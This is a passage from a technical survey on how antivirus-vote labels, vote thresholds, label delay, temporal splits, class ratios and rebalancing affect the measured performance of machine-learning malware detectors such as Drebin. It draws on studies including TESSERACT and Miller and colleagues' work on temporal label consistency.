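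The researchers then found that, counting all 65 engines, only 9.37% of files kept the same verdicts from day 50 to the end. The figure is so low because the test is very strict. A single change by any engine, on any day in the following eleven months, made a file unstable. Across the 341.7 million verdicts in the data, an engine changed its verdict in only about one daily scan in 130.

The files that passed the test were all files that no engine ever flagged. There were 1,352 of these among the 14,423 files, or 9.37%, the same share that passed. So every file with even one detection changed again after day 50, and the first 50 days of waiting added no stable files.

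Dropping the 15 least steady engines raised the share of files that were stable from day 1 to 43%, and keeping only the five steadiest raised it to 88%. However, one of those five, Avast-Mobile, labeled every file in the collection benign, so steadiness is weak evidence of accuracy.

Combining the verdicts helped much more than waiting. The share of files whose combined label changed at least once during the year depended on the threshold:

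| Vote threshold | Files whose combined label changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

A flip changes the combined label only if it moves the number of votes across the threshold. Most files had either almost no votes or very many, so few were near a threshold of 2. For any threshold from 2 to 31, fewer than 10% of the files changed label. At a threshold of 1, any engine's temporary mistake can change the label of a harmless file, and at 40 or 50 it can change the label of widely detected malware. The threshold the surveyed papers chose most often was therefore one of the least stable. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days to find and remove hazards, which cuts the share of changing labels at a threshold of 1 to 14.3%.

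They repeated the measurement on 2,071 new Android apps for 46 days. The main patterns were the same, but different engines changed most often.

### Engines that vote together

A threshold counts each engine's verdict as independent. Zhu and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the engines' sequences of daily verdicts, and found five groups of engines whose members had nearly identical sequences. The largest group had six members: GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, any two of them had almost the same sequence for 98% of the files. This group could therefore meet a threshold of four engines with what may be a single decision.

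Some groups have a simple explanation. AVG and Avast merged in 2016, and ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine. In other cases, one engine tended to follow others. The researchers counted how often an engine changed its verdict within a week after another had made the same change, and found that AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit followed many of the others. This doesn't prove copying because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, two engines may react to the same outside blacklist at different speeds. Either way, they suggest giving the members of such a group less weight.

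VirusTotal also changed its set of voting engines during the study, adding nine and dropping four. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) counts 71 engines, so four votes are a slightly smaller share of the total than they were of 65.

### Which threshold gives correct labels

A label can be stable and still be wrong, and detecting such errors requires files whose true status is known from another source. Zhu and colleagues created 356 such files. They ran four known ransomware programs through two tools that disguise code to make 120 new malicious files, and confirmed by hand that each still worked. They made 80 harmless files in the same way from two harmless programs, and compiled another 156 from ordinary programs, mostly using public source code.

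On the malware and the ordinary programs, thresholds from 2 to 15 worked well. The disguised harmless files were much harder to label correctly. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least one of them, and about a quarter flagged more than 70%, apparently because they treated the disguise itself as a sign of malware. With these files included, only thresholds between 45 and 55 kept precision above 95% while still catching half the malware. AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec, all well-known engines, were among those that flagged most of these files. The 80 files come from only two programs, so the exact rates mean little, but the mistake matters because legitimate companies also disguise code to protect it from copying.

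Salem (2020), in *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection*, instead labelled two sets of 100 apps by hand, the second containing only apps from 2019. He compared his labels with those that various thresholds produced between July and November 2019. Thresholds of 3 to 6 engines did best across both sets. A threshold of 1 did reasonably well on the older set and worse on the new one, partly because some engines flag whole categories of app. Tencent, for example, flagged any app made with App Inventor, a programming tool for beginners. Requiring half of the engines to agree missed much of the new malware.

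Accuracy on the 2019 apps could also change sharply within weeks. Salem measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than guesses. A rule taken from the Drebin work, which requires two votes from ten chosen engines, scored just above 0.3 on August 30, almost 0 on September 13 and about 0.45 two weeks later.

Labels were stable in the year-long study, but its files differed from Salem's. Zhu and colleagues took a large sample of whatever people submitted, and most of those files had vote counts far from any low threshold. Salem's recent malware had few votes, so small changes in the count could change a label, and in a set of 100 apps a handful of changed labels can change the score a lot.

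The recommended ranges for the threshold overlap at 3 to 6, and 4 has become a common choice. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends 4 and warns that higher thresholds miss much more malware. In *LAMDA*, raising the threshold from 4 to 10 would remove 58% of the apps labelled malicious.

*LAMDA* also reports that the threshold hardly affects a detector's score, whereas Salem found that it matters a great deal. The *LAMDA* researchers built ten datasets, each with all the benign apps but only the malware with one exact number of votes, from 4 to 13. With training and test apps from the same period, one type of detector had an F1 of 0.85 on the 4-vote set and 0.84 on the 13-vote set. But votes supplied the labels for both training and testing. If some of the 4-vote apps were really harmless, a detector that learned to flag them would still get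 credit. Salem trained his detectors on vote-based labels and tested them on apps he had labelled by hand, so wrong training labels could lower the score. His result is better evidence of how the threshold affects a detector's correctness, though it comes from only 200 apps.

In *Maat*, Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020) tried to replace the fixed threshold with a learned rule. Their method uses VirusTotal reports for apps whose status is known to find which engines are currently correct and stable, then trains a model to turn new reports into labels. They built it on reports for about 49,000 apps and tested it on Salem's hand-labelled sets. Its labels were more consistent over time than threshold-based ones, and detectors trained on them did better. They also found that no fixed set of engines was always the most accurate.

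The method still needs apps with known labels for training. Its malicious training apps came from a collection that required votes from at least half the engines, with manual checks on samples from each family. The training data therefore lacked malware that only three or four engines recognise, although a better rule would help most in these cases.

### How long a dependable label takes

Label delay is the time between a file's first appearance and a dependable label for it. In a 2016 paper on a detector that works with human analysts, Miller and colleagues quote the widely repeated figures that 66% of malware is detected within 24 hours, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. By these figures, a team that labelled its files after one day would miss about a third of the malware.

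The year of daily scans suggests shorter delays, at least for a low threshold. With a threshold of 2 engines, 7,006 files were labelled malicious throughout and 442 changed label. Even if all 442 were late detections, they would make up only 6% of the files ever labelled malicious. With a threshold of 40, the same calculation gives 65%. A file reaches a threshold of 2 once the two fastest of the 65 engines flag it, but it reaches 40 only after many of the slower ones do too. A figure for label delay is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule that defines detection.

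How soon a label arrives also depends on the kind of malware. VirusTotal receives many variants of known families, which engines can recognise at once. Van Liebergen and colleagues could assign 62% of new samples to a known family on first sight. They found that 0.3% of new samples had no detections at first but several later, which is about 3,000 files a day if a million new files arrive daily. Files reached VirusTotal a median of 4.4 hours after they appeared on the computers of one vendor's customers, so submission itself adds little delay.

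The 0.3% is probably too low, because VirusTotal doesn't routinely rescan old files, so old verdicts stay until someone requests a new scan. Salem and colleagues found an app that a published dataset listed as benign because no engine had flagged it in its last scan, in 2013. When they had it rescanned in 2018, 17 engines flagged it, and six months later ten did. Van Liebergen and colleagues found another 190,000 files that had no detections but are probably malware too, because they closely resembled groups of mostly detected files.

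Votes can also fall over time. *LAMDA* compares the current number of detections for its 369,906 malicious apps with the number in older records. By its yearly counts, 53% of the apps had gained votes, 16% had lost some and 30% were unchanged. Among the malicious apps from 2017, 24% had lost more than half their votes. *LAMDA* also lists 2,985 of the apps as now benign, but this looks like a mistake because the yearly numbers are identical to those for malware without a family name, all of which had at least four votes.

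Researchers disagree about how long to wait before collecting labels. An earlier method for weighting engines assumed that labels settle four weeks after submission. Zhu and colleagues found that this does not hold for individual engines, and they conclude that waiting for months brings little benefit. Their conclusion fits their sample, in which most combined labels were right or wrong from the first day, but fits less well for new malware with two or three votes, where a later scan can change the label. Joyce and colleagues collected their final verdicts at least 90 days after a file first appeared.

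*Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* reports that the family names automatic tools derive from VirusTotal also change over time. An experiment that keeps certain families out of the training set could therefore divide the same files differently if it were repeated a year later.

### Judging a detector by its competitors

If antivirus engines supply the labels for a test, the test measures how closely a new detector agrees with those engines. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 files are malicious and the engines together recognise 900 of them. Detector A reproduces the engines' labels exactly. Detector B catches 870 of the 900 and 80 of the 100 that the engines miss. Neither detector flags a harmless file.

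| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Malware it really catches | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| TPR in the test | 900 / 900 = 100% | 870 / 900 = 96.7% |
| FPR in the test | 0% | 80 / 9,100 = 0.88% |

Detector B protects users better but scores lower on both measures. A detector can't score above the engines on such a test, even if it was built to catch what they miss.

The distortion is large compared with the false positive rates vendors want. About half of the new files on VirusTotal have no detections. If 0.3% of all new files are malware that engines flag only later, they make up about 0.6% of the files with no detections on the first scan. A perfect detector tested against first-scan labels would therefore appear to have a false positive rate of about 0.6%, six times the 0.1% that Nguyen and colleagues give as the maximum for a production system.

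Labels can also reflect the engines' biases. If many engines flag disguised code whether or not it is harmful, a detector trained on their votes will probably learn to do the same, and a test labeled by the same engines will count those flags as correct. The engines on VirusTotal also behave differently from the products people install. Zhu and colleagues compared the VirusTotal and desktop versions of 36 engines and found that most of the desktop versions raised fewer false alarms but caught less malware.

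High detection thresholds make the labels more certain but the test easier. For the machine-learning part of their study, Aonzo and colleagues accepted a file as malware only if more than 21 engines flagged it, so their collection contains only malware that many products already detect. They took goodware from a moderated software collection and dropped anything with more than three detections to exclude borderline cases. They also hid the engines' verdicts from their models, since the verdicts had supplied the labels.

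Avoiding this circularity requires labels that don't depend on antivirus engines' votes, and the existing sets of such labels are small. Even if all 200 of Salem's apps were harmless and a detector flagged none of them, the test could only show a false-positive rate below about 1.5%. AI agents that reverse-engineer programs might make larger sets affordable, provided they can't look up the engines' verdicts before labeling.

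Until then, most of the errors will be in the labels of recent malware. The malicious apps in Salem's older set had 15 to 20 votes on average, while those from 2019 had about seven, and most harmless apps in both sets had none. A threshold of 15 would therefore label much of the older malware correctly but miss most of the newer malware. *LAMDA* may show the same effect. It aimed to collect about 50,000 malicious apps for each year but found only 794 for 2024 and 23 for 2025 with at least four votes. *LAMDA* attributes the shortfall partly to the four-vote requirement and partly to a shortage of recent apps.

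A drop in a detector's score on the latest samples is hard to interpret. The detector may be failing on new malware, or its correct alarms may be counted as false because too few antivirus engines have flagged the files yet.

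## Published detectors re-tested with realistic dates and class ratios

Researchers can measure how much a test's setup affects a detector's score by changing only the dates and class ratio while keeping the detector and labels fixed. Kan and colleagues did this with two Android detectors in TESSERACT, a study that is also a free software tool for running such tests. One of them, Drebin, had an F1 of 0.98 in the most favourable test and 0.47 in the most realistic one.

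### The TESSERACT experiment

The study covers 259,230 apps from AndroZoo, dated January 2014 to December 2018, of which 26,387 are malware. Malware makes up between 8% and 12% of the apps in every month. Kan and colleagues used the same labelling rule as *LAMDA* and left out apps with one to three votes, about 9% of AndroZoo, so even their hardest test contains no borderline samples.

Besides Drebin, the study tested DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. The 2019 version, led by Feargus Pendlebury, was smaller, with 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016.

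The researchers argue that a realistic test has to meet three conditions:

- Every training sample is older than every test sample.
- In each period of the test, the goodware and the malware come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test set is close to its share in actual use, which they took to be 10% for Android.

Earlier work had proposed the rule about training dates, which excludes random splits. The rule about matching periods keeps a detector from scoring well without learning anything about malicious behaviour. If the malware comes from an old archive and the goodware from a current app store, a detector can separate them by the Android functions they call, because old apps can't call functions that Google added later.

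These rules are now common in the field. *DRMD* (2025), which trains a detector by reinforcement learning, lists all three as requirements for a valid evaluation. They restrict the dates of the samples but not of the labels, so a test can satisfy them even if the detector was trained on labels that nobody had at the time. A stricter rule, temporal label consistency, forbids this.

The main results are F1 scores. The percentages in this table are the share of malware in both the training set and the test set:

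| How the samples are split | Drebin, 90% | Drebin, 10% | DeepDrebin, 90% | DeepDrebin, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Test includes apps older than the training apps | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Goodware and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Training before testing, same period for both classes | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

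The 0.49 is probably a misprint for 0.94, since the same cell is 0.93 in the 2019 version and a program that called every app malicious would score 0.95.

### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Drebin's F1 falls from 0.98 to 0.85 when malware drops from 90% to 10% of both the training and test sets, and to 0.47 when the training samples must also predate the test samples. The first drop understates the effect of the class ratio because both sets change together. When Kan and colleagues reduced malware to 10% in the test set alone, F1 fell to 0.55. Training on 10% malware as well raised it to 0.85.

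Two F1 scores for the same detector at different class ratios are enough to work out its TPR and FPR, because

F1 = 2π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR + π)

where π is the share of malware in the test. Solving this for Drebin gives approximate rates:

| Split | Malware in training | TPR | FPR | F1 at 10% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 90% | 98% | 18% | 0.55 |
| Cross-validation | 10% | 84% | 1.5% | 0.85 |
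| By date | 90% | 68% | 20% | 0.39 |
| By date | 10% | 36% | 2% | 0.47 |

The fall from 0.98 to 0.55 comes entirely from the change in class ratio. The detector wrongly flags about 18% of goodware in both tests, but the second test has 81 times as much goodware for each malicious app.

The class ratio can't explain the fall from 0.85 to 0.47, since malware makes up 10% of the test set both times. The FPR barely changes, while the TPR drops from 84% to 36%. Over the four test years, Drebin missed 13,251 of roughly 20,500 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms. So realistic dates hurt Drebin almost entirely by making it miss more malware, which users are less likely to notice than false alarms.

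Some of this drop may be due to a smaller training set rather than drift. In cross-validation the detector trained on about 233,000 apps from all five years, whereas in the dated test it trained on fewer than 58,000 from 2014. Its F1 over the first three months of 2015 was still about 0.75, so the smaller training set probably explains no more than 0.10 of the drop, and the rest came after those three months.

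DeepDrebin's F1 of 0.36 looks too low. In a later table, Kan and colleagues report 4,711 false alarms and 13,180 missed malicious apps for what appears to be the same test, which works out to an F1 of about 0.45. A neural network's results vary between training runs, which might explain the difference. If 0.45 is right, the two detectors did about equally badly.

Drebin's original paper reported a TPR of 94% at an FPR of 1% on 5,560 malicious apps and 123,453 harmless ones. Malware made up about 4% of that data, less than in TESSERACT's realistic test. At that ratio, the reported rates give an F1 of about 0.87, close to the 0.85 in the table, so 0.98 should not be read as Drebin's originally published score. The main fault of the original test was its random split, which ignored dates. Class ratio was a bigger problem for MaMaDroid, a detector that models the order in which an app's functions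 call each other. Its original paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. In the 2019 version of TESSERACT, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 under cross-validation with 90% malware, 0.83 under cross-validation with 10%, and 0.32 with 10% malware and realistic dates.

### When mismatched dates lower the score

Taking goodware and malware from different periods raised Drebin's score in the 2019 version, from 0.58 with matched periods to 0.77 with mismatched ones. In the larger study it lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.30, although researchers usually expect an error in the test design to raise a score.

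Both results make sense if the detector learns to classify apps partly by age. If the training malware is older than the training goodware, the detector will treat signs of an old app as signs of malware. This raises its score when the test malware is also older than the test goodware, and lowers it otherwise.

The realistic setting has the lowest score in only two of the eight columns in Kan and colleagues' full table, and ties for lowest in a third, although they write that it gives the worst performance in most cases. The three rules are still worth following because they imitate deployment, but someone who judged a test by how low its scores are would sometimes pick the wrong one.

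### Area under time

A single F1 for four years of apps doesn't show when a detector failed. Kan and colleagues therefore calculate F1 separately for each month and average the results into a measure called area under time, or AUT:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here fₖ is the score in month k and N is the number of months. If the monthly F1 scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the first two months average 0.8, the last two average 0.6, and the AUT is the average of those two values, 0.70. A perfect detector has an AUT of 1. The AUT is an average of the monthly scores in which the first and last months count half as much as the others.

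Over 48 months, Drebin has an AUT of 0.50 and DeepDrebin 0.49. Drebin's AUT is higher than its F1 of 0.47 on the whole test because AUT weights each month about equally, however many apps it contains. By year, Drebin's AUT is 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, and DeepDrebin's is 0.69, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.37. The decline isn't smooth. Drebin's AUT falls from 0.55 in one quarter of 2018 to 0.14 in the next.

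The length of the test can change which detector looks better. The 2019 version followed the detectors for 24 months and found that deep learning did best, with an AUT of 0.64 against 0.58 for Drebin. The larger study found a similar lead over 24 months but none over 48, and the researchers withdrew the general claim. Results also depend on the starting date. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) found standard deviations of 0.06 for Drebin and 0.10 for DeepDrebin across different time splits, so a gap of a few hundredths on one split is weak evidence that one detector is better.

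AUT also doesn't show the direction of change. Monthly scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give the same 0.70 as the declining series, although someone choosing a detector today would much prefer the improving one. Kan and colleagues address this by also reporting AUT over shorter windows.

Other researchers have adopted AUT or a similar measure. *EXE-Bench* (2026) ranks Windows detectors partly by their F1 over successive periods and keeps the decision threshold fixed at the value chosen for deployment. This is sensible because choosing a new threshold for each period would require labels that a user doesn't have. *SEED* (2026) calculates AUT from the area under the precision–recall curve instead of F1, so the result doesn't depend on one threshold, though it still depends on prevalence.

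An AUT based on F1 can also give high scores to detectors that few vendors would use. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a benchmark track that ranks Android detectors by AUT on four rounds of 25,000 apps each, with nine harmless apps per malicious one and no limit on FPR. At that ratio, a detector with an FPR of 2% can outrank one with an FPR of 0.1% if it catches more malware.

### Windows programs and PDF files

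Drift was milder outside Android. For Windows, Kan and colleagues used 255,499 harmless and 148,231 malicious programs from 2017 and 2018, taken from EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. Gradient-boosted trees trained on the first three months had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21.

Three features of the data make this figure hard to compare with Drebin's 0.50. Malware is 37% of the collection, which raises F1. Programs counted as malware only if they had at least 40 detections, so the test leaves out most malware that is hard for antivirus engines to detect. However, EMBER's creators deliberately put harder malware into the 2018 data, and the detector's TPR fell sharply in January 2018. Part of the apparent drift over time therefore comes from a change in how they chose the samples.

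Detectors also declined slowly on newer data. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested detectors on Windows files from June 2023 to December 2024, divided by date into four equal groups. From the earliest group to the latest, the F1 of a detector based on EMBER's features fell from 0.948 to 0.905. A detector that turns programs into images fell from 0.932 to 0.898, and the AsmRAG detector, which compares a program's code with known samples, fell from 0.968 to 0.951. All three declined far less than Drebin did over a similar period.

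Kan and colleagues used 1,465,737 harmless and 102,234 malicious PDFs from 14 weeks in 2012. A detector trained on the first four weeks had an AUT of 0.97 over the other ten. They suggest that the features are robust, because many PDF attacks rely on embedded JavaScript, but also that ten weeks may be too short for drift to appear. The short period is probably not the full explanation, since Drebin was already down to 0.75 in its first three months.

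Nobody has a good estimate of the class ratio for Windows programs or PDFs in general, so Kan and colleagues kept the ratios of the original collections. A more careful approach is to report results for several ratios. The test protocol in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) trains only on files that predate the test files and repeats the main measurements over a range of ratios, including one malicious file to 55 harmless ones. It also evaluates the same detector on a random split of the same files to measure how much the random split inflates the score.

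### Changing the balance of the training set

The class ratio of the test set has to match reality, but researchers can choose any ratio for training. They can remove goodware (undersampling), add copies or artificial variants of malware (oversampling), or make each mistake on malware count for more (class weights).

All of these methods make the detector raise more alarms. Drebin's training procedure sets the boundary between the classes to minimise total error. If malware becomes a larger part of the training data, missed malware becomes a larger part of that error, so the boundary moves towards the goodware. In the dated test, raising the share of malware in training from 10% to 90% increased the share of malware Drebin caught (TPR) from 36% to 68%, but also increased the share of goodware it wrongly flagged (FPR) from 2% to 20%.

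Kan and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for the best training ratio without using the test data. It splits the training year into eight months for training and four for validation, while keeping to the three rules. It then tries different shares of malware in steps of, for example, five percentage points, mainly by removing goodware that is far from the boundary. For each share it retrains the detector and calculates AUT on the validation months. The algorithm keeps the share with the highest AUT, provided that a chosen error rate stays under a limit. The user can aim for F1, precision or recall. These are the results for Drebin over 48 months:

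| Malware in training | Aim | False alarms | Missed malware | AUT of F1 | AUT of precision | AUT of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None (natural ratio) | 3,201 | 13,251 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 55% | F1 | 12,053 | 10,409 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 5% | Precision | 2,616 | 15,637 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 95% | Recall | 48,891 | 5,878 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Tuning for F1 brought a very small gain in F1 and many more false alarms. Drebin caught 2,842 more malicious apps but raised 8,852 more false alarms, about three for every extra detection. If malware made up 1% of apps instead of 10%, there would be about 34 for every extra detection. DeepDrebin did better, with a tuned share of 20%. Its AUT rose from 0.49 to 0.53, with one extra false alarm per extra detection. Tuning for precision lowered Drebin's precision over the four years, although it had raised it slightly over the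 first two.

The ratio that works best on four months of validation data may not work best later. For Drebin, the 2019 version of the algorithm set the ratio at 25% malware and the later version set it at 55%, although both trained on apps from 2014 (the older version couldn't go above 50%). In the 2019 results, tuning Drebin for recall even produced a higher test F1 (0.64) than tuning it for F1 (0.62). MaMaDroid had the largest gain, from 0.32 to 0.53, but its false alarms also rose, from 274 to 4,160.

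Tuning also improved the Windows detector's AUT from 0.80 to 0.83 and the PDF detector's from 0.97 to 0.98. These comparisons would be more convincing at equal false-positive rates, because lowering the decision threshold also increases both detections and false alarms, without retraining. Kan and colleagues point out that a new training ratio can change the shape of the decision boundary as well as its position, but the AUT figures don't separate the two effects.

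### When the training ratio should match the test

In *Machine Learning Based Malware Detection*, a US Naval Academy study, Markel (2015) tested every combination of seven training ratios and seven test ratios, from 0.1% to 90% malware. He used 122,799 malicious Windows programs and 42,003 harmless ones, and described each by 40 numbers, mostly from the file header. Each training set had 31,500 files and each test set had 3,500.

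Markel scored the detectors with a version of F1 that gives 90% of the weight to precision, because antivirus engineers had told him that vendors care most about avoiding false alarms. These are some of the scores for random forests, which combine many decision trees:

| Malware in test | Trained on 0.1% | Trained on 1% | Trained on 10% | Trained on 50% | Trained on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
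| 50% | 0.650 | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.957 |
| 10% | 0.643 | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.910 | 0.709 |
| 1% | 0.584 | 0.883 | 0.760 | 0.484 | 0.182 |
| 0.1% | 0.458 | 0.584 | 0.262 | 0.098 | 0.025 |

On a balanced test, every training ratio from 1% to 90% malware gives a score above 0.95, so that test alone offers little reason to care about the ratio. When 1% of the test files are malicious, scores range from 0.182 to 0.883. Detectors usually did best when the training ratio was close to the test ratio, and this also held for a separate set of features. As Markel had expected, ensembles, which combine several models, did not fix the problem. At 1% malware, the best single decision tree scored 0.827 and the best random forest 0.883, but all the methods did badly at 0.1%.

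The rows and columns for 0.1% are unreliable because each training set had only about 32 malicious files and each test set had three or four. Markel repeated each test ten times, which only partly helps. The result at 1% is more striking because a random forest trained on only about 315 malicious files did much better there than one trained on 15,750.

The loss probably comes more from the decision threshold than from anything the forest learned. Markel used the software's default settings, which raise an alarm when malware seems more likely than not, and didn't correct the scores for the new prevalence. That correction, or a higher threshold, might recover much of the loss without discarding 15,000 malicious files. Markel did find, though, that the training ratio affects which features are most useful. When he trained detectors on one feature at a time, the ten best features at two different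 ratios had only four in common.

Markel's advice to match the training ratio to the test ratio seems to conflict with TESSERACT's tuning, which chose 55% malware in training for a test set with 10%. Markel reports that his trends also hold for ordinary F1, so his emphasis on precision doesn't explain the conflict. Drift is a more likely explanation, because he sampled his files without regard to date. TESSERACT's results support his advice when dates are ignored. Under cross-validation, Drebin's F1 on a test set with 10% malware was 0.85 after training on 10% malware and 0.55 after training on 90%. With realistic dates, the gap shrinks to 0.47 against 0.39. If a detector misses too much new malware, training it on a higher share of malware can help by making it flag more files, whether or not it has learned anything new.

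### Oversampling when labels are late

Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, tested oversampling on data streams with drift and late labels. They ran 15 learning methods on six synthetic streams and six real ones, including card fraud, network intrusions and electricity prices. None of the streams contained malware files, so the results apply to malware detectors only by analogy.

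Six of the methods were plain learners, and the other nine added some form of resampling. Most of these nine used SMOTE, which creates artificial samples of the rare class at points between real ones. Late labels are a particular risk with SMOTE because, if the rare class changes before new labels arrive, the artificial samples will resemble the old version and reinforce an outdated decision boundary.

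While an item waited for its label, each method could also revise its prediction using labels that had arrived for other items. This recovered much of the performance lost to delayed labels on two of the real streams that drifted, and made little difference on the stable ones. Awad and Sengar then tested whether oversampling increased the benefit of revising. Of nine pairs of an oversampler and a plain learner, only one showed a statistically significant improvement on the real streams. That pair used naive Bayes, a simple method that adapts slowly to change, and even with oversampling it wasn't the best choice for any stream.

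This result applies only to the benefit of revising, not to the final score. A resampling method reached the highest final score on four of the six real streams, but it beat the best plain learner by only 0.004 to about 0.03, and it processed extra samples equal to 0.25 to 15.8 times the length of the stream. The methods that did best on synthetic data mostly did not do best on real data.

The scores also overstate how well resampling works when the rare class is very rare. Awad and Sengar use the geometric mean of the detection rates for the two classes, which doesn't depend on prevalence. In the card data, 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent. A detector with a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 5% would score 0.90, about as high as the best methods on that stream, but fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real.

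Awad and Sengar recommend defaulting to a plain learner that adapts to drift, resampling only where the rare class is hard to learn, and reconsidering the choice as the data change. That seems reasonable for malware too. Revising a prediction is less useful for malware, since a program may already have done its damage before the revision. SMOTE also suits Drebin's features badly, because a synthetic point halfway between two apps can have half a permission, which no real app has.

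### What rebalancing cannot add

Undersampling makes sense when there is far more goodware than a team can process, especially if much of it is near-copies. It is risky when the detector needs a very low FPR. False alarms often come from unusual harmless programs, such as legitimate software that disguises its code, and random deletion removes many of the few examples from which the detector could learn to classify them as harmless.

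Oversampling and class weights keep all the goodware, and they help most when a learner would otherwise ignore the rare class. Ten copies of a malicious file have much the same effect on most learners as giving it a weight of ten. Both methods also multiply the effect of any wrong label. Copying files before splitting the data can also put the same file in both the training and test sets.

A team that can set its own decision threshold should first compare a model trained with any of these rebalancing methods to one trained on the original data, at the same false positive rate. If the rebalanced model's true positive rate is no higher, rebalancing has achieved no more than moving the threshold would.

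Drebin's main problem was that it had no examples of malware that appeared after its training data ended, and none of the methods supplies them. Rebalancing raised Drebin's AUT over four years from 0.50 to 0.51. When Kan and colleagues instead added every new app, with its label, to the training set each month, the AUT rose to 0.79, but this required 201,490 new labels.

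## Experiments that delay or ration labels

TESSERACT retrained Drebin at the end of each month on that month's final labels. In practice, some of the labels would still have been wrong then, and few companies could pay experts to check them all. Other experiments delay the labels, limit their number, or do both.

### Training on labels from the future

In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) measured how much late labels matter. They collected 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014, about 1% of all submissions. They trained an initial model on the first year of data, then retrained it every week on earlier files and tested it on the next week's files. Like Drebin, the detector computes a weighted sum of features. Its features describe each file and the file's behaviour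 in a sandbox.

For the final labels, they counted a file as malicious if at least four of 32 antivirus engines flagged it. In February and March 2015, at least eight months after the last file had arrived, they rescanned every file with fewer than ten detections, which gave the engines time to catch up. These final labels decided in every test whether the detector was right. Only the training data differed:

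| Training files and labels | Malware detected at 0.5% FPR | Malware detected at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, final labels | 92% | 92% |
| Earlier files, final labels | 91% | 92% |
| Earlier files, final labels after one week | not reported | 84% |
| Earlier files, final labels after four weeks | not reported | 80% |
| Earlier files, labels available at the time | 72% | 76% |

The last row follows Miller and colleagues' rule of temporal label consistency, which requires training labels to have been available before the test files appeared. Suppose one engine detects a malicious program when it arrives on 3 March, and twelve detect it by June. Under a four-vote rule, a detector retrained on 8 March should treat the program as benign in training. If a researcher uses the June label instead, the detector trains on a malicious label that was not yet available, and will probably catch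 the variants that arrive on 10 March. The June label is still the right one for checking whether the detector's verdict was correct.

Ordering the files by date lowered detection by one point, and restricting the labels lowered it by another 19. Date order mattered far more in TESSERACT, probably because its main test trained Drebin once and did not retrain it for four years. With weekly retraining, drift has little time to build up if the labels are correct. A study that retrains often and follows all three TESSERACT rules can therefore still overstate detection by 19 points.

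The most recent labels matter most. Even if every file got its final label after one week, detection at 1% FPR would be 84%, so the first week accounts for half of the 16-point gap. The one-week and four-week figures are also optimistic, because some malware stays undetected for much longer.

The engines' early mistakes mostly consist of labelling malware as benign. Among files with more than one scan, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, while 0.25% lost that many. During training, a mistake on a file labelled benign counted about 33 times as much as a mistake on one labelled malicious. This weighting helps to prevent false alarms, but it also gives malware mislabelled as benign a strong influence on the model. A detector with more even weights might lose fewer than 19 points.

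Temporal label consistency should also apply to any language model inside a detector. Security companies publish reports on new malware, often with file hashes and descriptions of how it works, and these reports can end up in a language model's training text. If a model finished training in 2026, its training text may include reports on malware from 2024, so a test on that malware could break the rule even if the researchers dated every file and label correctly. A safer test would use malware that appeared after the model's training ended.

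### Eighty reviews a day

Miller and colleagues then added a small number of expert reviews. Each week, their system labels a file malicious if the engines agree that it is, but it doesn't assume that a file is benign because they didn't detect it. The current model scores the undetected files and labels those with very high scores as malicious. A reviewer judges a limited number of files with the next-highest scores, and the system labels the rest benign. A file that the reviewer judges benign gets ten times the usual weight in training, because the far more numerous engine labels would otherwise outweigh it.

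With ten reviews a day, detection at a 0.5% false-positive rate rose from 72% to 77%. With 80 a day, it reached 89%, close to the 91% the detector achieved when all its training files had final labels. The first ten daily reviews added about 0.5 percentage points each, and the next 70 added about 0.17 each.

Whether 80 reviews a day is a small number depends on how long each one takes. At ten hours per file, they would require 100 analysts, but at the 87 seconds that experts needed in Aonzo and colleagues' game, one analyst could finish in two hours. The collection received only about 1,200 new files a day on average, so the reviewer saw roughly 7% of them. VirusTotal's full stream was about 100 times larger. Miller and colleagues point out that a company could limit the number of reviews by training on a sample of its files, as they did.

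The experiment simulated human review by revealing a file's final label, taken from scans at least eight months after the collection ended. It also used these labels to score the detector, so a perfect reviewer could never disagree with the test. A real analyst would sometimes disagree with the labels, for example by recognising malware that the engines never flagged.

Miller and colleagues also simulated reviewers who recognise 90% of malware and mislabel 5% of goodware as malware. With 80 reviews a day, detection was then 82%, seven points lower than with perfect reviewers but ten points higher than with none. This result may be optimistic because the simulated mistakes are random. Real experts often misjudge the same files, as they did in Aonzo and colleagues' game. If they consistently misjudge one kind of program, a detector can learn the mistake, whereas random errors partly cancel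 out.

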